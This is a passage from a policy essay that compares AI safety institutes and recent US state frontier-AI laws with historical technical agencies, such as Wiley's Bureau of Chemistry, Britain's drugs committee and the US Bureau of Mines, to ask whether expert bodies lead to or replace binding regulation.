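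| Did officials give the institute as a reason not to legislate? | No | Partly: they set it up "to support" reliance on existing laws | No: they cited existing laws |
| Did the government drop a planned law when the institute came? | The bill lapsed eight weeks later, with other unfinished bills | Yes, within weeks | There was no bill |
| What else explains the missing law? | Deadlock, Trudeau's resignation, then a focus on growth | Business opposition, hopes of investment, a new minister | A long preference for light regulation |
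| Did the institute help with a law or argue for one? | No public sign | It would carry out assessments under the planned law | No law to help with |
| Did demand for a law fall afterwards? | Unclear | No: it grew after the Medicare breach | Unclear |

Only Australia gives much support to critics who say that institutes replaced binding law. Its ministers dropped a law and announced an institute as part of one policy, but the institute was too weak an argument to sustain that policy after a serious incident.

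### Three state laws

Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed AI safety bills without an institute to test AI models. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois legislators approved SB 315 in 2026.

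CSIS compared the three laws. Each requires a developer to write a safety framework, assess and reduce the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, and publish the framework, though it may redact sensitive parts. The laws cover models helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models committing cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human control, and people losing control of a model. They differ in their checks on developers.

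| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, on the same terms | Compulsory |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

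California relies on disclosure. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. A lawyer can prove that failure without testing the developer's model. Whistleblowers help because employees know what the company does in practice.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The directors of UK AISI expressed worry about such models in a letter in November 2026. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California enacted this requirement fourteen months before the letter.

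New York gave the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The state is building expertise after legislating, as the European Commission did with its AI Office. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the office can judge what developers file.

Illinois shifted the technical work to outside auditors and put duties on them as well as on developers. The auditors, rather than the state, therefore need staff who can test a frontier model. When Australia announced its own plan for independent checks, Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The same question applies in Illinois, because few organisations can evaluate frontier models. An auditor paid by a developer also has a reason to avoid offending it.

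### What the states had to know

The three legislatures used measures that require no testing, although people who favor testing before legislation argue that a law needs measures of risk that only testing can supply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers that have at least $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a company's accountants and engineers know both figures.

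These measures are crude. CSIS noted that Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computing power used to train well-known models, listed only three models above that threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers know their own figures better than outsiders, so the laws probably cover more than these two companies. But a model trained with little computing power could be very good at hacking and still fall outside them. Newsom gave this as his main reason for vetoing SB 1047, and he later signed a law with the same computing threshold, narrowed further by a revenue test. He may have thought a crude threshold mattered less when the duties were lighter.

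An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, so that lawmakers could extend the law to them, but legislators dropped the provision. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model itself, but doing so well requires people who can recognise a dangerous model. Testing expertise would have been useful to California after the law passed, to judge whether smaller developers posed such a risk.

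The states relied on outside expertise. After the SB 1047 veto, Newsom commissioned a report from academics, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Biden's executive order. CSIS found that many of the same researchers, campaigners and companies had contributed to the state bills and the European Code of Practice. For example, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the working group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter. Government institutes are part of that exchange of ideas, so their work may have helped indirectly, but a legislature can write a modest law without an institute of its own.

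The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and California's SB 53 contained a similar requirement for part of the summer of 2025. These provisions would have demanded the most technical skill, but legislators removed both, which CSIS attributes to industry opposition. Illinois kept the same requirement a year later, so lobbying seems to have limited the New York and California laws more than a lack of expertise did.

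A state that legislates without testers can penalise a company that publishes no framework, but it will struggle to act against one that publishes a weak framework and follows it. This matters because CSIS concluded that the laws that passed were the ones that mirrored what the industry already did, and some of that practice is poor. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which reported in 2025 that only three of seven leading companies described substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group graded developers on the promises they had made in Seoul and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse.

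The reporting duties are also narrower than they look, because American legislators define a catastrophe as around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Albanese said the direct consequences of the Medicare breach were minor, so a comparable duty probably would not have made OpenAI report it to a state government. The European Code of Practice requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

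The states took on the easiest of the four powers. All three laws require disclosure, and Illinois also makes developers open their models to auditors. None of the laws lets the state test a model itself, order a fix or block a release, and legislators have dropped the shutdown requirement that helped to make SB 1047 contentious. A state would need its own experts, or very good advisers, before it could responsibly use those stronger powers. The defenders are right about this, but it only affects which duties to impose first. A British law like California's would have needed almost none of UK AISI's technical staff.

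Australia plans to go further than the states by having its institute assess frontier models under a legal duty. The institute's A$29.9 million is roughly a quarter of what UK AISI receives in a single year. The parliamentary committee asked for more funding, and the government had not said how much the institute would get for the assessments.

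## Technical agencies that came before regulation

Before AI safety institutes, other expert bodies worked in fields that their governments had yet to regulate. American chemists analysed food for decades before Congress let anyone prosecute people for adulterating it. A committee of British doctors vetted new medicines for years without the legal power to stop any of them. Six older bodies have histories long enough to test the argument that a state should build expertise before it legislates.

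Congress or Parliament passed a binding law within six years of the best-known work of each of three bodies: the US Bureau of Chemistry, Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs and Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority for embryo research. The US Bureau of Mines existed for 42 years before its inspectors could order miners out of a dangerous pit. Federal scientists studied air pollution for 15 years before Congress required national limits on it. The American guidelines on gene splicing date from 1976 and still serve in place of a law.

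### Wiley's chemists and the food law

The US Department of Agriculture appointed its first chemist in 1862. His successors kept finding food fraud, and in 1879 one of them, Peter Collier, recommended a national law. Swann (2006), in *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection*, counts about a hundred food and drug bills in Congress over the next quarter-century. Harvey Wiley succeeded Collier in 1883 and made adulteration the main focus of what became the Bureau of Chemistry. His staff could analyse samples, publish the results and advise Congress, but they had no power over food companies. A firm selling apple scraps, glucose and coal-tar dye as strawberry jam could continue unless a state had its own law against it.

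In December 1902 Wiley began the experiments that made him famous. Congress had paid for a study of whether manufacturers should use preservatives, and in what quantities. Teams of twelve volunteers agreed to eat only what the bureau served them, including large doses of borax, formaldehyde and other additives, and to hand over their bodily waste for analysis. Junod (2002) writes in *The Poison Squad Revisited* that the men reported temporary ill effects but the group finished in fine health. Ira Remsen, a chemist at Johns Hopkins University, later led attempts to reproduce the studies and disputed some of Wiley's conclusions.

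The trials were scientifically weak but very effective as publicity. According to Junod, they suddenly drew the public into the debate over food bills, after nearly two decades of little interest. Wiley had not planned this. He refused formal interviews at first, so journalists questioned the cook through a basement window, and a *Washington Post* reporter named the volunteers the "Poison Squad". Here a government tester with no powers increased demand for a law, whereas the crowding-out experiments suggest that a weak measure reduces it. The difference is probably that the bureau's work alarmed people and the newspapers covered it. An institute that gives most of its results to developers in confidence is much less likely to have that effect.

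Part of the food industry wanted a law before the public did. Young, in *The Long Struggle for the Law*, explains that honest producers were losing business to cheaper adulterated goods. In 1879 a wholesale grocer offered a prize for the best draft statute, and an English food analyst won it by adapting the British law of 1875. Companies also wanted relief from contradictory state laws. One jam maker complained that "we have to manufacture differently for each state". AI developers asked Washington for federal rules in 2026 partly to escape conflicting state laws too. But whiskey blenders and makers of patent medicines opposed a food law, and they quietly used parliamentary procedure to stop a bill that had twice passed the House.

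Congress finally acted after a scandal over meat, which it had dealt with separately from other food since 1890. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy packing plants in Chicago, a government inquiry confirmed the account, and meat sales fell by half. President Theodore Roosevelt insisted that the Speaker of the House hold a vote on the food bill. He signed it and a separate meat inspection act on 30 June 1906.

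Swann gives Wiley as much credit as he gives the journalists, because Wiley kept up the pressure for years and united women's clubs, state officials, doctors and pharmacists behind the bills. But Swann also doubts that technical evidence could have succeeded alone. A chemist's 1846 book documented drug adulteration, but Congress banned adulterated drug imports in 1848 only after people blamed bad medicine for heavy losses among American troops in Mexico. Wiley supplied the evidence and also campaigned, making speeches across the country while on the government payroll. The head of an institute inside a British ministry could hardly campaign that way for a bill that ministers had shelved.

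U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906) put the testers at the centre of enforcement. Under section 4, the Bureau of Chemistry examined samples of food and drugs. If it found a violation, the Secretary of Agriculture had to pass the results to a federal prosecutor, and under section 10 a court could have the goods seized and destroyed. The bureau had 28 inspectors in the field by June 1907. *Harvey Wiley*, a profile by the Food and Drug Administration, which succeeded the bureau, treats Congress's decision to choose the bureau over two other departments as a tribute to Wiley. Defenders of the AI institutes hope that testers there will gain authority in the same way.

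The authority was modest, however. The act did not mention factory inspections and provided no way to keep a dangerous drug off the market. Courts often imposed fines of little more than $50, and one chief chemist complained that some firms seemed to regard them as a licence fee. Wiley quarrelled with Roosevelt over saccharin, and the President appointed a board of scientists, chaired by Remsen, to review Wiley's decisions.

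Congress did not require approval of new drugs before sale until 1938, 32 years after the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. In the 1930s the FDA exhibited dangerous products that companies were selling legally, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, but bills to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Then in October 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold an "elixir" made with diethylene glycol without checking whether the solvent was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The government could charge the company only with misbranding, on the grounds that an elixir had to contain alcohol and this one did not. Congress passed the approval requirement the following June.

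The Pure Food and Drug Act took effect on 1 January 1907, four years after Wiley's trials began, but nearly 28 years after the first broad bill and more than 44 years after the Department of Agriculture hired a chemist. Counting from the trials can make it seem that testing leads quickly to regulation, but the longer gap after the first bill suggests that a capable technical body can work for a generation while Congress debates legislation.

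### Dunlop's committee

The American law of 1938 helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. The FDA never approved it for general sale, but British doctors prescribed it because Britain had no system for checking new drugs before companies sold them. In November 1962, after the drug's effects had become public knowledge, a sub-committee of government advisers recommended an expert body to review the evidence on new drugs before doctors tried them on patients, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament.

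Ministers accepted a voluntary scheme the following April. Hansard (1963) records that two members of the sub-committee, one of them an MP, had dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. The government replied that it was already reviewing the law with a view to legislation, which would take time on so complex a subject, and that action on safety "should not wait upon this legislation". Sixty years later Sunak's ministers also chose to act before legislating, but their reason was that AI was not yet well enough understood, whereas the ministers of 1963 needed time to prepare a bill.

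The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work at the beginning of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh professor of therapeutics. Its members were part-time, mostly practising doctors, supported by a small full-time staff. Companies submitted chemistry and toxicity data for each new drug, and the committee decided whether the drug could go to clinical trials and later whether it could be sold. The committee judged the companies' evidence and did not run its own tests, so it had less first-hand knowledge of a drug than UK AISI has of a model.

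Dunlop's committee could block drugs because the companies had all agreed to abide by its decisions. No AI institute has that power, even by consent. UK AISI's founders announced that it would not give pass or fail verdicts, which were almost all that Dunlop's committee gave. By February 1965 the committee had rejected ten drugs, which the minister would not name, and had no evidence that anyone had marketed them, according to Hansard (1965). Hansard also records that in the scheme's early months the Ministry of Health could trace only one case of a company selling something it had not submitted, which involved two new formulations of the same standard drug.

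A former assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal* wrote in *The Spectator*'s *Red taping drugs* (1970) that companies complied because any company foolish enough to defy the committee would plainly have forced the government to legislate. The threat was believable because ministers kept repeating it. Kenneth Robinson had attacked the voluntary scheme in opposition before becoming Minister of Health when Labour won the 1964 election. In April 1966 he told MPs that legislation was necessary and would come "when Parliamentary time permits" (Hansard, 1966). Ministers who shelved the British AI bill used much the same language, but Robinson introduced his bill within two years.

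The committee itself asked for the law. In its annual report for 1965, it said that the lack of statutory powers had not hampered it because manufacturers had cooperated, but that Parliament should make the arrangements permanent. It apparently did not fear that legal powers would lose it the industry's goodwill. Members may have realised that this goodwill depended on a threat and would weaken if the threat did.

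Robinson's speech on the second reading of the Medicines Bill, in early 1968, is the best testimony in the six cases for setting up a technical agency before regulating. He told MPs that the committee's four years of work had shown the need for flexibility, and that without that experience "it would have been a less good Bill" (Hansard, *Medicines Bill*). His praise is more credible because he had opposed the voluntary scheme. But he was presenting the bill years after the scandal that prompted it, so he also had an interest in describing the wait as useful.

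The bill supports his account. It required a certificate before a clinical trial and a licence before sale, and it barred ministers from refusing a licence on safety grounds until they had consulted an expert committee. If the committee was inclined to advise against a drug, it had to hear the company first. The company then had 28 days to say it wanted to argue its case before a new Medicines Commission. Robinson thus kept independent doctors closely involved in decisions, as Dunlop had, while giving the state the final word. Dunlop became the commission's first chairman.

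The success of the voluntary scheme also gave opponents of the law their best argument. The *Spectator* article praised decisions that took less than three months on average, staff who telephoned companies instead of writing to them, and a budget far below the FDA's. It said the committee had not made one important mistake, so "why monkey about with it?" Critics expect AI institutes to give opponents of binding law the same argument. The article came too late to stop the Medicines Act, which Parliament had passed two years earlier. Ministers began issuing licences in 1971.

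The writer was partly right about the act's drawbacks. Hartley and Maynard (1982) reported that it had delayed clinical trials, though the government later cut the delays substantially by exempting suitable trials from the certificate. Hartley and Maynard even discussed returning to a voluntary scheme like Dunlop's. But companies had agreed to obey Dunlop's committee when memories of thalidomide were fresh and a law was on the way. It is uncertain whether they would have obeyed such a committee in 1982, when neither was true.

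### Licences for embryo research

Britain repeated the pattern with human embryos. After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 she recommended a statutory authority to license both fertility treatment and research. Ministers did not introduce a bill at once, and in March 1985 the Medical Research Council, a public funder of medical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue entry, describes it as an interim measure until the government legislated.

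Clinics and laboratories submitted proposals to the authority, whose members usually visited before deciding whether to grant a licence. The law did not require anyone to apply, and working without a licence was not an offence. The authority's influence came from its two founders, one of which funded research and the other of which represented the specialists who carried out the treatment.

Scientists' fear of a much harsher law probably helped bring about this one, which no disaster had prompted. In February 1985, a month before the authority opened, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill from Enoch Powell that would in effect have banned embryo research. The bill ran out of time, but researchers could see that without credible rules they might lose their work altogether. The threat of a ban gave them a reason to accept licensing that a company selling a popular product does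 not have. The nearest equivalent in AI is Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which had far less support in Parliament.

The government published its proposals in 1987, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act on 1 November 1990. No licensing body could settle whether embryo research was acceptable at all, so the act had to, and MPs voted that April to allow it up to 14 days after fertilisation. In *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, a legal article on the act, Montgomery called it the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable. A voluntary authority run by scientists and doctors could keep order, but it could not provide democratic accountability.

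Under UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* (1990), a statutory authority took over from the voluntary body, with a power to enter premises and a list of criminal offences. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. Like the voluntary body, the new authority licensed treatment and research. The two probably resemble each other because both followed Warnock's report, which had recommended a single authority for treatment and research before the voluntary body existed. The voluntary body probably helped by showing that licensing and visits worked in practice, and by giving MPs five years of supervised research to judge.

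The interim body may also have let ministers take their time. The act came six years after Warnock's recommendation, and in the meantime a minister asked by journalists about uncontrolled experiments on embryos could point to a licensing authority. AIM25 contains no evidence that officials reasoned this way. The authority did make its temporary status clear in 1989, when it changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority.

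### Advice to the coal mines

In the decade before 1910, more than 2,000 American coal miners died at work each year. The explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, in December 1907 was the worst mining disaster in the country's history, and Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines to study accidents and how to prevent them. The Bureau's founding statute denied its staff "any right or authority in connection with the inspection or supervision of mines", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*. The project, which campaigns for regulation by collecting industry's past objections to it, also quotes a 1908 trade paper: "Legislation cannot remedy the evils which result from the perversity of human nature."

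Trump's order on frontier models contains a similar clause, which rules out compulsory licensing. In both cases, politicians created or used a technical body and wrote into its mandate that it could not quietly become a regulator.

Congress added mine safety powers one at a time, according to the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which now enforces the mine safety laws.

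- 1941: federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines, though they had no rules to enforce. *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, an article on the later law, notes that they could not require companies to follow their recommendations.
- 1947: Congress approved the first federal safety standards for coal mines. Inspectors could report violations to the mine's operator and to the state, and the standards expired after a year.
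- 1952: inspectors could order miners out if there was imminent danger, and the government could fine an operator who defied the order or refused them entry. It could not fine anyone for breaking the safety standards themselves. Mines with fewer than 15 employees were exempt until 1966.
- 1969: a new act required more inspections and attached fines to violations, a year after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners.

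The bureau therefore gained access to mines after 31 years, a limited power to stop work after 42 and strong enforcement after 59. Defenders of the AI institutes assume that legislators can add powers later. The history of the mines shows that they can, but each addition may take about a decade and more deaths. The 1952 act came seven months after an explosion killed 119 men at West Frankfort, Illinois. The Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977*, from an archive of West Virginia politics, describes the whole series of mine safety laws as reactive legislation that the coal lobby kept weak.

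The fair measure of the bureau's delay is the 15 years from 1937 to 1952 rather than the full 42, because a federal safety law would probably not have survived in court before then. For most of the bureau's early life, the Supreme Court treated mining as local business beyond the reach of Congress, and in 1936 it struck down a federal act regulating the coal industry for that reason. The Court changed course the following year. Until then the bureau had no federal safety law to displace, and states ran their own inspections. The 15-year delay is still three times as long as Britain took with medicines.

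The bureau's research did influence the law. For thirty years, its engineers had urged companies to spread crushed rock on mine floors and walls so that coal dust could not carry an explosion, and the 1952 act made the practice compulsory in many mines. Until then, the research had protected miners only where an owner chose to pay for the precaution.

Meanwhile, the Byrd Center writes, the bureau came to care more about production than safety. In 1973 the Secretary of the Interior moved enforcement to a separate agency, to avoid any appearance of conflict with the bureau's job of developing mineral resources. In 1977 Congress moved enforcement out of the department altogether. CAISI similarly tests frontier models while also defending the industry against foreign rules. A body with both jobs and no duty to enforce anything may gradually give more weight to the interests of the industry it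 deals with every day.

### Air pollution research

In October 1948, smog from a zinc works and a steel plant settled over Donora, Pennsylvania, for several days and killed about 20 people. Seven years later, Congress passed the Air Pollution Control Act, which gave the federal health department money for research and for advising states but left pollution control to state and local governments. Federal scientists could not inspect factories or order them to install filters.

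The Clean Air Act of 1963 gave federal officials their first power to act against pollution that crossed state lines. They had to hold a conference and then a hearing before they could go to court, and they seldom got that far. In 1965 Congress authorised emission limits for new cars. Car makers had resisted, but they came to prefer a single national standard because California was already setting its own limits and other states were considering the same. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits on new cars, with an exception for California. The 2026 bargaining over federal AI testing and state AI laws is similar, except that the car makers got a binding federal standard in return.

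The 1970 Clean Air Act required national limits on the main pollutants, deadlines for states to meet them, and a cut of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars within five or six years. It followed a rapid rise in public concern rather than any single disaster. Millions of people had joined the first Earth Day that April, and President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival at the next election, were competing to look tougher on pollution. The Senate approved its version 73 to 0.

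Federal scientists had already published reviews of the health effects of several pollutants, so Congress could give the new Environmental Protection Agency 30 days to propose limits for those pollutants and another 90 to settle them. The agency issued its first set in April 1971, which it could not have done without the earlier research. Fifteen years of study helped the regulator, but it did not need all fifteen, because officials in 1970 still disagreed about what level of sulphur dioxide was safe and set a limit anyway.

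The long wait for regulation had less to do with science than with a belief that clean air was the states' responsibility. Federal research was consistent with that belief, and it let members of Congress do something about smog without confronting the states or the coal and steel industries. As with mining, the agency did not create the reluctance to regulate, but it made that reluctance easier to sustain.

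### Guidelines on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared creating a new disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and the following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, worked out safety principles at Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and set levels of laboratory containment for the rest.

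The guidelines were not legally binding, but a university that ignored them could lose its grants. This gave NIH leverage over researchers that CAISI does not have over AI companies, which earn little from government. NIH had no such leverage over private firms, and that gap was the main argument for legislation. A committee of federal agencies recommended a statute in 1977, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. The most prominent, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Without waiting for a federal law, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own rules for Harvard, MIT and any company working in the city.

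Every federal bill to regulate recombinant DNA research failed in 1977 and 1978. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, fearing a permanent bureaucracy to guard against a danger that might not exist. The sponsors disagreed on whether federal rules should override stricter local ones such as Cambridge's. Their case also weakened when experts who met in the summer of 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Kennedy gave up his bill that autumn. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and companies said they would follow them voluntarily.

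The guidelines are the clearest example among the six of a non-binding arrangement that permanently took the place of a law. Opponents of the bills could argue that a workable system already existed, which made it easier to let the bills lapse. They also turned out to have a good case on the danger, since fifty years later nobody has traced an epidemic to such an experiment, and the drugs, crops and pesticides that came out of the research fall under other statutes. Learning before legislating can show that a law is unnecessary, though defenders of sequencing tend to assume that it ends in one. UK AISI's evidence so far has pointed toward the need for a law.

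NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it promoted the research it supervised. Critics made this point in 1977, and the later relaxation of its rules would have looked better if an independent body had decided on it. An ordinary statute would have given the decision to a regulator that did not award grants.

### What the quicker laws had in common

Both British bodies started work after someone in authority had said that a law should follow. In 1963 ministers had a legislative review under way, and the Warnock committee had recommended a statutory authority before the doctors and scientists created their own body. The founders of the British AI institute did not commit to a law. Labour promised one in 2024, which put it in a similar position to Robinson's in 1966. But Robinson repeated his commitment in office and acted on it, while Labour's ministers let theirs fade, a difference that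 neither government's testers caused.

Support from the people a law would bind also seems to matter. Some food makers preferred a law to the cheating they expected from competitors, embryo researchers preferred one to the ban they expected, and car makers eventually preferred one to the patchwork of state rules they expected. Coal owners and most gene-splicing scientists did not want a law, and they resisted one for much longer or never accepted one. If so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests for binding federal rules are among the more hopeful signs for an American law. But companies that ask for a law in general may still oppose a particular bill, as the whiskey blenders and patent medicine makers did.

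Accidents and scandals usually did more than the agencies' findings to get laws passed. *The Jungle* led to the passage of the food act, thalidomide led to the drugs committee and then the act, and explosions prompted each of the mining laws. The agencies' work affected what the laws contained more than when they passed. Australia's plans for AI followed the same order, with the Medicare breach first and a role for the institute afterwards.

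UK AISI turned three in November 2026. The drugs committee and the embryo authority were each about five years old when Parliament passed their acts, so UK AISI's age alone does not yet show that it is a substitute for a law. The intervals below start when the body, or its relevant work, began.

| Body | Powers before the law | Years until an enforceable law | Trigger | Did its evidence or staff shape the law? |
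|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Chemistry (additive trials, 1902) | Analyse, publish, advise | 4 from the trials; 28 from the first broad bill | Meat scandal, after long pressure from honest producers | Yes, both; the bureau then examined samples under the act |
| UK Committee on Safety of Drugs (1963) | Veto by agreement with companies | 5 to the act; 8 until licensing began | Thalidomide | Yes; Dunlop chaired the new commission |
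| UK Voluntary Licensing Authority (1985) | Licences and visits by consent | 5 to the act; 6 until the new authority took over | Public controversy and the threat of a ban | Partly; the Warnock report had set out the design first |
| US Bureau of Mines (1910) | Research and advice; right of entry from 1941 | 42 to limited powers; 59 to strong ones | Repeated explosions | Yes, on technical standards |
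| US federal air pollution research (1955) | Research and aid to states | 8 to a weak power; 15 to national limits | Public concern and political rivalry | Yes; its reviews made quick limits possible |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA (1976) | Withdrawal of grants | None after 50 | None; fears subsided | No law to shape |

Five of the six bodies ended up with an enforceable law in their field, but this sample probably overstates the odds because people looking for precedents tend to start with an existing regulator and trace its origins. Swann and Junod were historians on the FDA's staff when they wrote about Wiley's chemists, and the most convenient list of mining laws is on the website of the agency that enforces them. An advisory body that published reports for ten years and then closed has no successor to employ a historian, so it is easier to overlook. Historians may forget Britain's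 Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation for the same reason.

Nobody knows how many other such bodies there have been. If there were only twelve others, and none led to a law, the share that did would fall from five in six to five in eighteen, or 28%.
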